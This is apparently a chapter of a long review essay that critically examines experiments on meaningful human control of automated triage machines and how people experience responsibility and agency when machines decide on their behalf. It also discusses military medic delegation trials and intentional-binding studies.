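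### Deciding with a machine's help

With the advice machine, the participants found the work strenuous but felt adequately in control. On average, they rated how responsible they felt for the patients' well-being at 4.58 out of 5. They said their decisions fitted both the guidelines and their own values.

However, when the machine's advice differed from their decision, many participants took this as a sign to change it. They assumed that the advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best", but it came from the ten non-experts. The participants therefore felt most responsible in a round where many of them deferred to people who knew less about triage than they did. This is close to what Wood calls offloading, and it suggests that feeling in control is poor evidence of having used one's own judgement. *Resilience Towards Bias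 in Artificial Agents* (2021), a student thesis, similarly found that participants doing pandemic triage did not resist biased advice from a machine that gave no explanations.

The participants liked that the divided-work machine sped up the task. But five struggled to keep an overview because every bed the machine filled left one fewer for their own patients, and they felt they had to watch the machine's patients as well. The other two noticed that the machine followed their stated values and left it to work. One participant deliberately left patients with the machine so that those patients would get care sooner. All the participants valued being able to overrule the machine's division of the work.

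The average rating for responsibility was slightly lower in this round, at 4.16. One participant missed the round because of a technical fault, so the average comes from six people. Their ratings fell by only two or three points in total, which could easily be chance.

### Watching the machine decide

In the last round, the participants could only watch. All of them objected to being unable to overrule the machine, and two also complained about the pace. One felt left out of the team and explained, "I don't play a role in the decision making process". None felt they had exercised control by answering the questions about their values.

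Mistrust does not fully explain their discomfort. Two participants said the machine had complied with their answers, and three said they understood its reasoning, which made them trust it more. But one of them added that this did not mean always agreeing with its decisions. A health professional can understand exactly how the machine used her answers to assign a patient to a ward and still think the patient belonged in intensive care.

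Four participants, who were stressed by the pace, felt no motivation to supervise the machine. The researchers see a danger in this, since people who do not feel responsible for a machine may not bother to control it. But participants could not control the machine in this round, so watching it could only have helped them give better answers in a later round, and there was none. As the researchers describe the design, the person answers the value questions again after every task to correct what the machine got wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues included the same repetition in their 2020 forerunner of the design. The experiment asked the questions once and ended after the pre-instructed round, so it left out the repetition that would have given participants a reason to pay attention.

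The participants made little use of the machines' explanations in any round. With the advice machine, they complained that there was too much text to read under time pressure. With the pre-instructed machine, two seldom read any. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". The others read some because they disagreed with a decision or were curious, but everyone felt that they learned more from watching the machine than from reading. Afterwards, they all called the explanations useful. That is weak evidence that explanations would help, since people can easily approve in an interview of something they had no time to use during the task.

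### Delay, or the missing veto

The researchers concluded that people feel in control when they can see the effects immediately. A participant who takes a patient back from the divided-work machine sees the effect at once, but if she says younger patients should come first, the effect appears only later, spread over many decisions. The researchers suggested that machines should show the consequences of an instruction in advance, for instance by simulating the decisions they would make. This is much like showing the doctor in the hospital example a dozen invented patients before she confirms her answers.

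The suggestion is sensible, but the experiment cannot show that delay was the problem. Taking a patient back also lets the participant decide about that particular person, which answering a general question does not. Participants mainly complained that they could not overrule the machine. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one group a preview of the machine's decisions but no veto, and another group a veto but no preview. If the first group felt in control, delay would be the better explanation.

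The participants' answers may also have made little difference. Under the scoring rule, a single preference could never move a patient from one kind of care to another, though it might have decided which of two waiting patients got the last bed. A participant who wanted priority only for medical staff could have watched all 16 decisions without that answer changing any of them. The researchers do not report how the seven answered. If most of them expressed only one preference or none, their impression that the questions gave them no control was largely correct.

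### A definition that includes the feeling

The researchers proposed a definition of meaningful human control with three measurable parts. The combined behaviour of the person and the machine must comply with the ethical guidelines, it must fit the person's own moral values, and the person must experience control. They explicitly do not require a human to take part all the time. A machine can make every decision and still be under meaningful human control, for example if people instructed it beforehand and then establish that it follows those instructions.

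Two participants were in almost exactly that position. They had instructed the machine and seen it comply, yet they did not feel in control. By the researchers' definition, they therefore did not have meaningful control over the pre-instructed machine, however well it placed the patients. The experiment did not show how well it placed them, because it explored only the third part of the definition and did not check the decisions against the guidelines or the participants' values.

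Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, later drew a stronger conclusion. They wrote that the participants had dissociated themselves from the machine's decisions, and that this suggests prior control "contributes little" to meaningful human control. They think people may learn from experience that machines lack a sophisticated grasp of the context. Their own experiment, with 21 participants, compared the designs on all three parts of the definition.

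The interviews support the narrower claim that answering four questions once contributed little to the feeling of control. This matters for meaningful human control only if that feeling is part of the definition. If the test is whether others can rightly hold a person responsible, she can be responsible without feeling responsible. A landlord who tells an agent to reject tenants with children may feel detached from each refusal, but few people would excuse him on that ground.

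The detachment is more troubling given the tracing condition, which requires somebody who understands her own responsibility for the machine. The researchers had told the participants to stay critical because they would be responsible for its behaviour, but they still felt responsible only for their own decisions. They may have accepted that they were answerable for the machine without feeling responsible for it. But if they thought that its decisions were no longer their responsibility, they did not understand their position, and the tracing condition would fail even though somebody had formally accepted responsibility. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these cases, because the researchers asked how responsible participants felt for the patients' well-being, not whether others could blame them for a bad decision.

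### How far the evidence goes

The researchers called their study exploratory and meant it to guide later experiments. A sample of seven people can reveal a problem but is too small to show how common it is. The four volunteers may also have had little experience of allocating intensive-care beds, which differs from giving first aid at an event.

The fixed order of the rounds is a more serious weakness. Participants encountered the pre-instructed machine after three rounds of making decisions themselves, near the end of a two-hour session. Losing the power to decide probably felt worse than never having had it, and some participants may also have been tired. The researchers could have started some participants with the pre-instructed machine to see whether they minded it less.

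The questionnaire on control was also a poor fit for that round. Five of its eight statements concerned decisions that "I made", but the participants had made none. None of the statements directly addressed whether they felt in control, so the finding is based on the interviews. Before the experiment, the researchers had listed discomfort as a likely disadvantage of the pre-instructed design, which may have influenced what the interviewer asked or noticed.

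Some of the paper's numbers do not agree. It reports at different points that three, five or all seven participants preferred the advice design. Five is the most plausible figure for those who ranked it first. It cannot have been all seven, because one participant favoured the pre-instructed design on condition that a person could overrule the machine, which would have made it a different design. The paper also describes how seven people coped with the divided-work round, although only six completed it. However, its reports of the participants' discomfort, and of their main reason for it, are consistent.

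The experiment also had people watch decisions in rapid succession that they could not change. In the earlier design it grew out of, the person was free to do other things after stating her values, as the doctor on the wards does. She would not see a patient go to the wrong bed, so she might feel less discomfort and even less responsibility.

A larger experiment gives some support to the finding that people want to take part. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 people worked with a machine in a simulated firefighting task. Moral trust, agreement and meaningful human control were all higher when the machine was less autonomous. The machine divided decisions between itself and the person, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the divided-work design than about instructions given wholly in advance.

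### Medics who would delegate

Other research suggests that practitioners may accept a machine's triage decisions more readily if its priorities match theirs. McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested this in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* with 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The study was part of In the Moment, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. The researchers first assessed how each participant made difficult triage decisions, such as how far they favoured members of their own unit or put their own safety first. Participants then reviewed decisions by AI systems that matched their priorities closely, matched them poorly, or had not been adjusted for priorities.

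The better the match, the more participants trusted the system, though the correlation was modest, at a little over 0.2. When they had to delegate to one of two systems, they chose the matched one over the unadjusted one 85 percent of the time. This does not show how often they would have delegated if they could have kept the decisions for themselves. The seven health professionals compared delegating with deciding for themselves, and most preferred to decide.

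British and American researchers ran similar trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl, the British defence laboratory that led the trials, says they explored whether people are more likely to delegate to "someone or something" with the same priorities. Langford, in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, reports that the researchers set the AI either to mirror or to diverge from each participant's priorities, and told participants only afterwards that the "lead medic" was an AI. The delay kept participants' attitudes to machines from affecting their answers. The researchers were still analysing the results when Langford wrote.

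These trials measure trust and willingness to delegate, which are different from feeling responsible for the result. A medic may gladly leave triage to a colleague who thinks as she does and still regard the decisions as the colleague's. The medics also judged systems that researchers had matched to them, whereas the seven health professionals had themselves stated the values the machine was to follow.

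## A comparison of instructions in advance with control during the task

The interviews with seven health professionals showed how uncomfortable people can be with a machine that follows their instructions, but did not show whether such a machine makes bad decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues examined both in a larger experiment, run in February 2021 and published in 2025. When a person and a machine worked together during the task, decisions complied with the guidelines more often and more patients survived than when the machine relied on advance instructions alone. But the pre-instructed machine complied at least as often as people working alone, and participants did not rate their control significantly lower with it.

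The researchers mainly wanted to test whether their measures of meaningful human control work, and comparing the designs was a secondary aim. One of the three measures failed and the other two have serious flaws, so the results are weaker evidence about prior control than the paper's conclusion suggests.

### The experiment

The 21 participants were 19 to 47 years old, with an average age of 27. All had higher education and were comfortable with technology, and the researchers excluded anyone who worked in or studied medicine. Participants played a physician during "code black", the stage of the pandemic at which Dutch hospitals would have had to choose which patients to treat. The Netherlands never reached that stage, but many people feared it at the time, and the media were debating whether social factors should count. The researchers hoped this would make participants take the choices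 seriously.

Each participant first triaged 16 patients alone, with a printed copy of simplified Dutch guidelines. They then answered the four questions behind the scoring rule and did one round with each of the advice, divided-work and pre-instructed designs, in random order. This avoids a weakness of the 2021 study, in which everyone used the pre-instructed machine last. However, everyone still did the solo round first, when they had the least practice.

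The choice of patients created another problem. The researchers made four series of 16 patients and used one for each round, so everybody had the same 16 patients in the pre-instructed round and a different 16 in the advice round. The paper describes the series as similar, but if one was harder, perhaps because the sickest patients arrived close together, the design tested with it would look worse for reasons unrelated to control. Rotating the series among the designs would have prevented this.

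### Three measures of control

Subjective control is a person's experience of being in control. After each round, participants rated four statements on a five-point scale: whether they found it hard to keep an overview, whether they felt time pressure, whether their decisions had mostly been appropriate, and whether care was well distributed among all the patients. The software also showed them four randomly chosen patients again and asked how content they were with each decision.

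Normative control is the ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority, in this case the triage guidelines. Before the analysis, an expert judged, for each of the 64 patients, which of the three placements (intensive care, ward or home) complied with the guidelines. The score for a round was the share of its 16 decisions that complied.

Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the person's own values. A decision scored +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them, and 0 if it was unrelated to them. The researchers averaged these scores over the 16 patients.

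The researchers concede that compliance is weak evidence of control, because a team can comply by luck. A good fit with someone's values is weak evidence for the same reason. The faulty bed machine whose factory settings happened to agree with the doctor would score well on moral control without using anything she had told it. Testing whether a machine responds to a person's reasons, as the tracking condition requires, means changing the instructions and checking whether the decisions change. The researchers could have done this without any participants, by running the same 16 patients through the machine with the opposite answers and counting how many it sent somewhere else.

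### Less moral load, but no clear loss of control

The researchers also measured moral load, the effort people put into considering and applying moral principles. Participants rated whether they felt responsible for the patients' well-being, had to make choices where the guidelines were inconclusive, had to make choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, and felt uncomfortable with some of their choices.

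The researchers compared the ratings using the Friedman test, which checks whether people rank the rounds in a consistent order. A larger chi-squared value means more consistency. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the value has to exceed about 7.8 with four rounds or about 6.0 with three.

| Rating | Rounds compared | Chi-squared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral load | 4 | 9.44 | Lowest with the pre-instructed machine |
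| Self-rated control | 4 | 6.17 | No significant difference |
| Contentment with decisions | 4 | 3.74 | No significant difference |
| Liking for the task | 3 | 10.3 | Lowest with the pre-instructed machine |
| Believability of the task | 3 | 9.46 | Lowest with the pre-instructed machine |

Moral load was significantly lower in the pre-instructed round than in each of the other three, which did not differ from one another. Three of the four statements are about choices the participant had to make, and participants made none in this round. Low ratings on those statements were therefore accurate, and are not evidence that people stop feeling responsible once the machine decides. Only the statement about responsibility for the patients could reveal such detachment, but the paper reports only the average of all four ratings.

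The scale for self-rated control has the opposite flaw. Someone with no decisions to make has little reason to report time pressure "when making my choices", and the scale counts the absence of pressure as control. A participant who had no influence on the machine could also think that it had distributed care well. The researchers point this out, and add that some participants may have been thinking only of their own decisions. None of the statements is about whether the participant could affect what happened. The health professionals in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* answered the same eight statements on moral load and control, but an interviewer could then ask them what they meant by their answers.

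The average contentment score was 3.1, which the researchers take as a sign that participants felt in control. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, as the questionnaires did, 3.1 is barely above the midpoint. People can also be content with a decision somebody else made, and in experiments on choice blindness they sometimes defended choices they had never made. Several participants told the experimenter that they found the decisions oppressive, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing, which makes it less likely that they felt in control throughout.

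These results do not show that people feel equally in control under all the designs. The test of self-rated control included only 19 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. Differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about one time in ten if the design made no difference. The paper overstates its evidence, however, when it concludes that people are more likely to feel discontent with the pre-instructed machine's decisions. The average rating was lowest in that round, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

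In their conclusion, the researchers also treat the lower liking, believability and moral load as evidence about subjective control, although they had measured these separately. Participants may have found the pre-instructed round dull because they had nothing to do, and unbelievable because they doubted that a hospital would hand every decision to a machine. They could still have accepted that the machine was carrying out their instructions.

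### Guidelines and survival

Across all four rounds, 54 percent of the decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was lowest when people worked alone, higher with the pre-instructed machine, higher still with the advice design, and highest with the divided-work design. The researchers also used a simple model of the patients' health to calculate how many would be alive one simulated day later. The advice design saved the most patients, followed by the divided-work design.

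The next table gives the t-value for each comparison. The t-value is the average difference between two rounds relative to how much that difference varied from person to person. With 21 participants, values above about 2.1 are significant.

| Comparison | Guideline compliance | Surviving patients |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against person alone | Higher (3.15) | More (7.10) |
| Divided-work against person alone | Higher (5.58) | More (2.26) |
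| Pre-instructed against person alone | Not significant (1.57) | Fewer, but just short of significant (2.03) |
| Divided-work against advice | Higher (3.31) | Fewer (2.81) |
| Pre-instructed against advice | Lower (2.76) | Fewer (8.60) |
| Pre-instructed against divided-work | Lower (8.37) | Fewer (4.94) |

The researchers conclude that teams comply best when a human has the final word, but people working alone, who had the final word on everything, complied least. The two best designs also had both a person and a machine contributing. Practice may explain part of the result, since participants always worked alone in the first round. An experienced person might well comply better than the pre-instructed machine, but the experiment did not test this because nobody worked alone a second time.

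The high t-values also overstate how thoroughly the experiment tested the pre-instructed machine. The machine decided on the same 16 patients for every participant, and two participants who gave the same answers would probably have got the same 16 decisions. The 21 results are therefore more like one program run 21 times with slightly different settings than 21 independent trials. They show that the machine did worse with its 16 patients than the mixed teams did with theirs, but they are much weaker evidence about how it would do with other patients.

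There is also a problem with what counts as compliance. The expert, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience, judged the patients one by one without knowing how many beds the hospital had. But *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the official Dutch guidelines mostly compare patients who need a bed at the same moment. A triage team first looks at who has the best chance of survival. If that still leaves too many patients, the team gives priority to certain infected health workers, then to younger age groups, and finally draws lots.

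Even trained teams that compare patients do not always agree. In the spring of 2021, Abma and colleagues gave fictitious patient files to eight triage teams in four Dutch hospitals. The teams' rankings were similar overall, but they disagreed about a 22-year-old woman who had attempted suicide for the eighth time. Two hospitals gave her the first free bed, a third gave her the sixth, and the fourth did not admit her. Intensive-care specialists often had the most influence on these decisions. The judgment of a single ambulance nurse, even an experienced one, is a weak basis for deciding which placements comply, and Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that several experts would have been better.

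Because the expert ignored the number of beds, a physician can score higher by giving worse care. Suppose that eight of the 16 patients are severely ill, four moderately and four mildly. Three intensive-care beds and six ward beds are available, and no more become free during the round. The expert accepts only intensive care for the severely ill, only the ward for the moderately ill and only home for the mildly ill. Three severely ill patients get the intensive-care beds, and any placement of the other five counts as a violation. If a physician puts those five in the ward, only one ward bed is left for the moderately ill. She has to send the other three moderately ill patients home, which adds three violations, so she complies in 8 of 16 cases, or 50 percent. A colleague who sends the five severely ill patients home can give all four moderately ill patients a ward bed, and he complies in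 11 cases, or 69 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they show why 54 percent does not mean that people got almost half their decisions wrong. They may also help explain why the divided-work design came first on compliance but only second on survival.

Survival is a more natural test of good triage, but it is not one of the three parts of control. It also depends on a health model that the researchers designed to be plausible but do not claim is medically valid. The paper also reports differences in the survivors' average health. These are hard to interpret because the average excludes patients who died, so it could be higher under a design in which the frailest patients die.

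Both results could also be low because the machine followed its instructions. If a participant wanted older patients to come first, her answer replaced the guidelines' preference for the young in the machine's score, so the machine would break the guidelines by following her. If she wanted care workers to come first, the machine might give a bed to a nurse who would benefit less from it than a librarian, and lose a life in the model. Her instructions may be mistaken, but the result would show that she controlled the machine.

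### Saving a bed for someone sicker

Van den Bosch and colleagues think people did better partly because they looked ahead, which the pre-instructed machine could not do. For example, a person might have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, to save an intensive-care bed for somebody in greater danger.

The paper at one point describes this strategy as something many participants discovered, but its limitations section states that the study cannot show whether they used it or whether it helped. A participant who sent a severely ill patient to the ward may have been saving a bed, or she may have misjudged him or clicked in a hurry. Replaying the round with her and asking about the decision would have been a first step towards finding out.

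If people did save beds, this could explain why more patients survived, but probably not why more decisions followed the guidelines. Sending the fit patient to the ward counts as one violation, and giving the saved bed to a later patient prevents one, so the total usually stays the same. It falls if the expert had also accepted the ward for the first patient, and rises if the later patient never arrives. Survival can improve even when the total doesn't change, because the bed does more good for a patient who would die without it.

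Participants may have saved more patients in the advice round because they had more information rather than because they had more control. The advice machine showed them statistics from earlier patients along with its recommendation. People working alone did not have these figures, and the pre-instructed machine's scoring rule did not use them. For a fair comparison, the pre-instructed machine would need the same figures.

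People can also instruct a machine in advance to look ahead. The doctor in the hospital example could tell the bed machine to keep one intensive-care bed free until noon, or to send fit patients to the ward when only one intensive-care bed is left. Participants in the experiment could not give such instructions, because all four questions were about which social groups should come first. The machine's lack of foresight came from this questionnaire and scoring rule, and other machines that take instructions in advance need not share it.

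### The machine that did not seem to follow its instructions

The moral control scores were close to zero in every round:

| Round | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | −0.02 | 0.55 |
| Advice | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Divided-work | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Pre-instructed | −0.14 | 0.11 |

The overall average did not differ significantly from zero, and the rounds did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers conclude that participants' stated values did not influence the triage decisions. That may be true of the decisions people made themselves, but it is a very odd result for the pre-instructed machine, whose scoring rule contained the participant's answers.

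A faithful machine should normally score above zero. The paper explains the scoring for a patient whom the participant favours: +1 for intensive care, 0 for the ward and −1 for home. Suppose the scores are reversed for a patient in the other group, a bed is always free, and the participant's preference decides whether a patient's priority score is positive or negative. The 2025 scoring rule then leads to these results:

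| Symptoms | Favoured patient | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Intensive care (+1) | Ward (0) |
| Moderate | Ward (0) | Home (+1) |
| Mild | Home (−1) | Home (+1) |

If all six kinds of patient are equally common, the average is +0.33. Shortages and weaker preferences would lower it, but would not normally make it negative. The table also shows a fault in the measure. The machine's score falls when it sends home a favoured patient with mild symptoms, although she has no medical need for a bed and the participant never asked the machine to waste one. A series with many such patients could produce a negative score even if the machine followed every instruction.

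The published figures raise another doubt. A standard deviation of 0.98 is almost the largest possible for averages between −1 and +1. It would mean nearly every participant in the advice round followed their stated values for all 16 patients or went against them for all 16. This is hardly credible, so either the figure is wrong or the researchers didn't calculate the scores the way they describe.

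The paper's main explanation is that the questions prompted too little reflection, and another is that the patient cards may have been too abstract to stir any feeling. Participants may also have had no moral views about these characteristics. These explanations could explain why people's own decisions did not match their answers. They would not explain why a machine that used those answers also made decisions that did not match them, unless most participants had said that the characteristics should not count. The paper does not report how participants answered.

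The failure of this measure is the biggest gap in the study. A person who instructs a machine beforehand mainly wants to know whether it will do what she asked, and the experiment produced no usable evidence about that.

### What handing cases back can show

The comparison between the divided-work and pre-instructed designs is the most informative because both machines used the same answers and scoring rule. The divided-work machine differed by involving the person when scores were close or beds ran short. Compliance and survival were both clearly higher with her help.

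Scores counted as close if they were within half a point. This margin is wide, since one point separates mild from moderate symptoms and moderate from severe. Two severely ill patients who score 2.8 and 3.2 would count as close. When several severely ill people were waiting, the machine may have handed most of them to the participant, and she may have decided a large share of the round herself. The paper does not report how many cases she took.

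The human's judgement of the close cases may have been better than the machine's. She may have saved beds, or picked the most urgent patient from the waiting room instead of taking people as they came. Or she may have done well simply because the machine handled the easy cases and left her more time, which would also explain why people with a helper complied more often than people alone. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Each design also had its own series of patients, so part of the difference may be due to the patients rather than the designs.

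The comparison suggests that advance instructions work better when somebody is available for the cases they do not settle. It does not show that the instructions were useless, because the divided-work machine used them too and was part of the team that complied best. That person can also decide beforehand which cases to handle, because people write the rule for returning close scores before the task, much like the triggers that Baum and colleagues want to give AI agents. The result therefore favours having the hospital's machine place clear cases and return the others to a doctor, though it does not show what would happen on a night when no doctor is free.

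### Does prior control contribute little?

The claim that prior control "contributes little" to meaningful human control is based first on the 2021 interviews. Van den Bosch and colleagues say their own experiment confirms it, because people with direct control followed the guidelines more closely and got better results than people who relied on a pre-instructed machine.

Of the three parts of the study's definition, only normative control favoured human control during the task over instructions in advance, and only when the person had a machine's help. Prior control did no worse than control by an unaided person. Subjective control showed no significant difference, and the measure of moral control did not work. The survival results favour human involvement, but they measure the team's performance, not human control. A triage machine that took no instructions from anybody might save more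 patients than any of the designs, even though the participants would not control it.

The advice design is also a doubtful example of direct control, because a person who makes every final choice can still simply follow the machine's recommendation. Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues gave some participants biased advice in an exploratory study with the same kind of task (*Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, 2023). They found signs that these participants did not have enough control to correct it. If participants in the 2025 experiment mostly followed good advice, the higher compliance in that round may reflect the quality of the advice more than their own control.

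The larger difficulty is that no round of the experiment could show how much the instructions contributed. The researchers compared different amounts of human involvement during the task. To measure the effect of the instructions, they would have to compare a machine that has a participant's answers with one that runs on the guidelines alone. Four versions would be enough, with the machine either having the answers or not, and either returning hard cases to a person or deciding everything itself. If the answers made no difference, whether or not the machine returned hard cases, prior control of this kind would contribute little. If they brought the decisions closer to what participants wanted, it would contribute something, even if a person at the screen would add more.

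People cannot always choose between instructing a robot in advance and controlling it during the task. When a robot loses its connection, the divided-work design is impossible, so the people responsible for sending it out can decide only how well to instruct it and whether to send it at all. The experiment gives them a reason to keep a human involved where that is possible, but almost no guidance on how much good instructions can achieve where it isn't.

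### A weak version of prior control

The experiment also tested prior control under conditions in which one of its researchers would expect it to fail. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* that prior control works only if the environment is predictable and the person has "anticipatory awareness", the ability to imagine the situations ahead, including what the machine will do in them. Their example is a drone that photographs a village from a low height, on a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone flies over a funeral procession that nobody anticipated, the person who planned the route may have lost meaningful control. A short mission helps because the person has less to anticipate.

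The triage participants had some of this awareness, because they answered the questions after a round of triage and so knew what the patients and the shortages looked like. But they did not know how many patients would come, and new ones arrived at an irregular pace. More importantly, although a short video explained how they would work with each machine, the procedure did not include a preview of where their answers would send a patient. A participant who said that women should come first had no obvious way of knowing that this could keep a severely ill man out of intensive care while a bed was empty.

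Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish between giving a machine a precise plan and giving it a goal. They say that a person who gives a goal also has to understand how the machine will turn it into actions. "Give priority to health workers" is closer to a goal than a plan. Participants could state the goal, but the designers had decided what it would mean for a particular patient.

Participants also had no chance to revise their answers, though people who set rules for a real machine would normally correct them after bad results. Because the order was random, some participants had already watched the divided-work machine apply their values when they started the pre-instructed round. They might have noticed that it treated a group more harshly than they had intended, but nobody asked them again. Like the 2021 experiment, this one therefore left out the repetition that the original design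 called for.

The questions gave participants little room to express their values. Participants could not tell the machine how to weigh a small chance of saving one patient against a large chance of saving another, or when to depart from the guidelines. The researchers credit people with making these kinds of judgement during the task. The machine was also simple. A current AI system could discuss the instructions with the person and apply some that cannot be reduced to a score.

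The researchers suggest that people with triage experience might control the machine better than the participants did. Experienced physicians would probably also triage better alone and write better instructions, so medical training could narrow or widen the gap between the designs. A more useful experiment would let such physicians try their instructions on a dozen patients, revise the instructions, and then leave the machine to decide about new patients. An independent panel that knew how many beds were free could judge the results. Afterwards, the physicians could say where they would have placed each patient, without knowing who had made the decision.

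## How people experience and judge decisions they did not make

In the triage experiments, people rated their control after a machine had already acted. Such ratings can mix up two things that psychologists distinguish within the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an action and its effects. Felt agency is the unreflective impression of having done something, such as people have when they flick a switch and the light comes on. Judged agency is the answer they give when asked afterwards whether they caused it. One can occur without the other. For example, a doctor who instructs a machine may have no felt agency over what it does hours later, and still conclude on reflection that its decisions were hers.

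### How far an instruction seems to reach

Researchers measure judged agency by asking people about it. They can't measure felt agency that way, because the question makes people reflect, so they mostly use intentional binding, a distortion in people's sense of time that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people deliberately do something with a clear effect, the act and the effect seem closer together than they are. When the movement is involuntary, they seem further apart than they are. Suppose a tone follows a key press by 500 milliseconds. If people who pressed the key deliberately estimated the gap at 400 milliseconds, and people whose fingers were pushed down by a device estimated it at 550, researchers would conclude that only the first group felt that they had produced the tone.

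*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used this measure to examine how far the feeling of agency extends when a computer carries out an instruction. It reports two online studies, which analysed answers from 35 and 47 people.

In the earlier study, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. In half the rounds, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated the direction they had chosen. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each round, they estimated how long one of the gaps between these events had lasted.

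The square's direction made no difference to anybody, so the later study turned the task into a game. A ghost moved left or right, and the participant won or lost ten points depending on its direction. Didion and colleagues also removed the beep, so that the voice responded directly to the key press.

| Gap that participants estimated | Study with the square | Study with the ghost |
|---|---|---|
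| Key press to beep | Seemed shorter | No beep |
| Beep or key press to spoken word | No clear distortion | Seemed shorter |
| Spoken word to movement | Seemed longer | No clear distortion |

In both studies, felt agency extended only to the first thing that happened after the key press, which was the computer's spoken response with the ghost and just the beep with the square. Choosing a direction with an arrow key made no difference to any of the gaps.

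In the game, participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how far they had caused the ghost to move. When they had steered it towards the points with an arrow key, they mostly said that they had caused the movement. When they had pressed the space bar, they mostly said that they had not, whether they won or lost points, even though the ghost would have stayed still if they had not pressed it. People apparently judged their agency by whether they had chosen what happened, not by whether they had triggered it.

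Something similar happens when one person instructs another. Didion and colleagues modelled their work on an experiment by Pfister and colleagues, in which a leader pressed a button and a follower had to respond by pressing another. The leaders showed binding for the follower's action but not for its effect. The weak feeling of authorship may therefore come more from leaving the last step to somebody else than from using a machine.

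The timing results have two limitations. First, participants estimated the time between the computer's word and the movement, but never the time between their own key press and the movement. Second, the absence of binding shows that they did not experience the computer's act as their own, but they might still have felt that their key press had moved the ghost.

The other reason is statistical. People tend to overestimate short gaps and underestimate long ones, so the researchers corrected the estimates for the length of the gap. The corrected errors should average about zero over all the rounds, so if the average for one gap is negative, the other more or less has to be positive. In the game, the averages were −42 and +31 milliseconds. The study therefore shows that the gap before the spoken word seemed shorter relative to the gap after it, but it is less informative about exactly where binding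 stops. Uncorrected errors gave a similar pattern in the study with the square, which is reassuring.

Neither study tests prior control. Participants gave a new instruction in every round and saw its result within about two seconds, whereas the doctor answers once and the machine applies her answers until evening. If felt agency over the outcome is missing after two seconds, it is unlikely to be present after eight hours. Judged agency is more likely to persist, but the doctor's control falls somewhere between pressing the arrow key and pressing the space bar. She makes the specific choice to put younger patients first, but she does not decide that a particular patient should go home. The health professionals who felt detached from a machine that applied their values may have seen their answers as closer to pressing the space bar.

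Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility should make them stop and reflect, since designers can't rely on the feeling of agency. A hospital could make the doctor reflect by asking her each evening to explain two or three of the day's decisions from her own answers. If she can't, either she didn't understand the rule or it doesn't express what she meant.

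### Feeling less responsible with the same finger on the key

Most experiments on people and autonomous machines change how much say a person has during the task. Four of them bear on the doctor's case, but in none did participants give the machine values or rules beforehand. They can therefore show how people's sense of control and responsibility changes as their say during the task shrinks, but not how far good prior instructions might make up for that loss.

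*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study released as a preprint, had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. Each cadet saw a grid of 2,500 cells containing 100 groups of ten allies and, in two thirds of the rounds, one enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy, but if allies were nearby, it could also kill 10, 20 or 30 of them, with a probability between 10 and 50 percent. With 20 allies at a risk of 30 percent, for example, an attack would kill six allies on average, one more than holding fire.

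Each cadet played three blocks of 45 rounds with different amounts of help. With the least help, the software only marked the area where allies were at risk. In another block, it also showed how large the risk was on a scale from yellow to red. With the most help, it recommended whether to attack. The researchers call this an increase in system autonomy, although the system never acted by itself and a cadet pressed the key every time.

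At the end of each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 when the software only marked the area, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Ratings with the risk scale and the recommendation were both clearly lower than with the marked area alone, but the difference between those two fell just short of significance.

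The cadets' choices hardly changed. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94 percent of rounds with the marked area, 93 percent with the risk scale and 96 percent with the recommendation. The three-point difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was small but statistically significant. Their attack rate did not differ significantly between the blocks. In the rounds with allies at risk, they attacked 54 percent of the time. That is close to the rate that minimizing expected losses would produce, since attacking was better in seven of the 15 combinations of numbers and risks, holding fire was better in seven, and one was a tie. The cadets therefore seem to have mostly calculated the expected losses, with or without help, yet they felt less responsible when a machine had also calculated them.

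Intentional binding did not fall along with felt responsibility. Salatino and colleagues note that earlier studies also found that the two measures diverged. But the cadets estimated the time between their final key press and a tone that was the same in every block and did not indicate who had died. The recommendation could have changed how they felt about the attack without changing how they felt about the tone. Binding was also weaker in the rounds with allies at risk than in the easy ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, so it is hard to know what binding measured here.

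The lower ratings of responsibility need not be a mistake. A cadet who follows good advice shares the decision with whoever designed the adviser, and may be right to feel less responsible. The worry is that people will use the machine because it makes them feel less responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people divided money between themselves and another person, and those who involved an AI in the transfer gave away significantly less. The people most likely to involve it were those who normally care about others, and those who held the AI more responsible. The second group may have used the AI because they thought it would carry some of the responsibility, or they may have decided afterwards that it was responsible because they had used it. Scientific American describes related experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to an AI.

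### One option, or two

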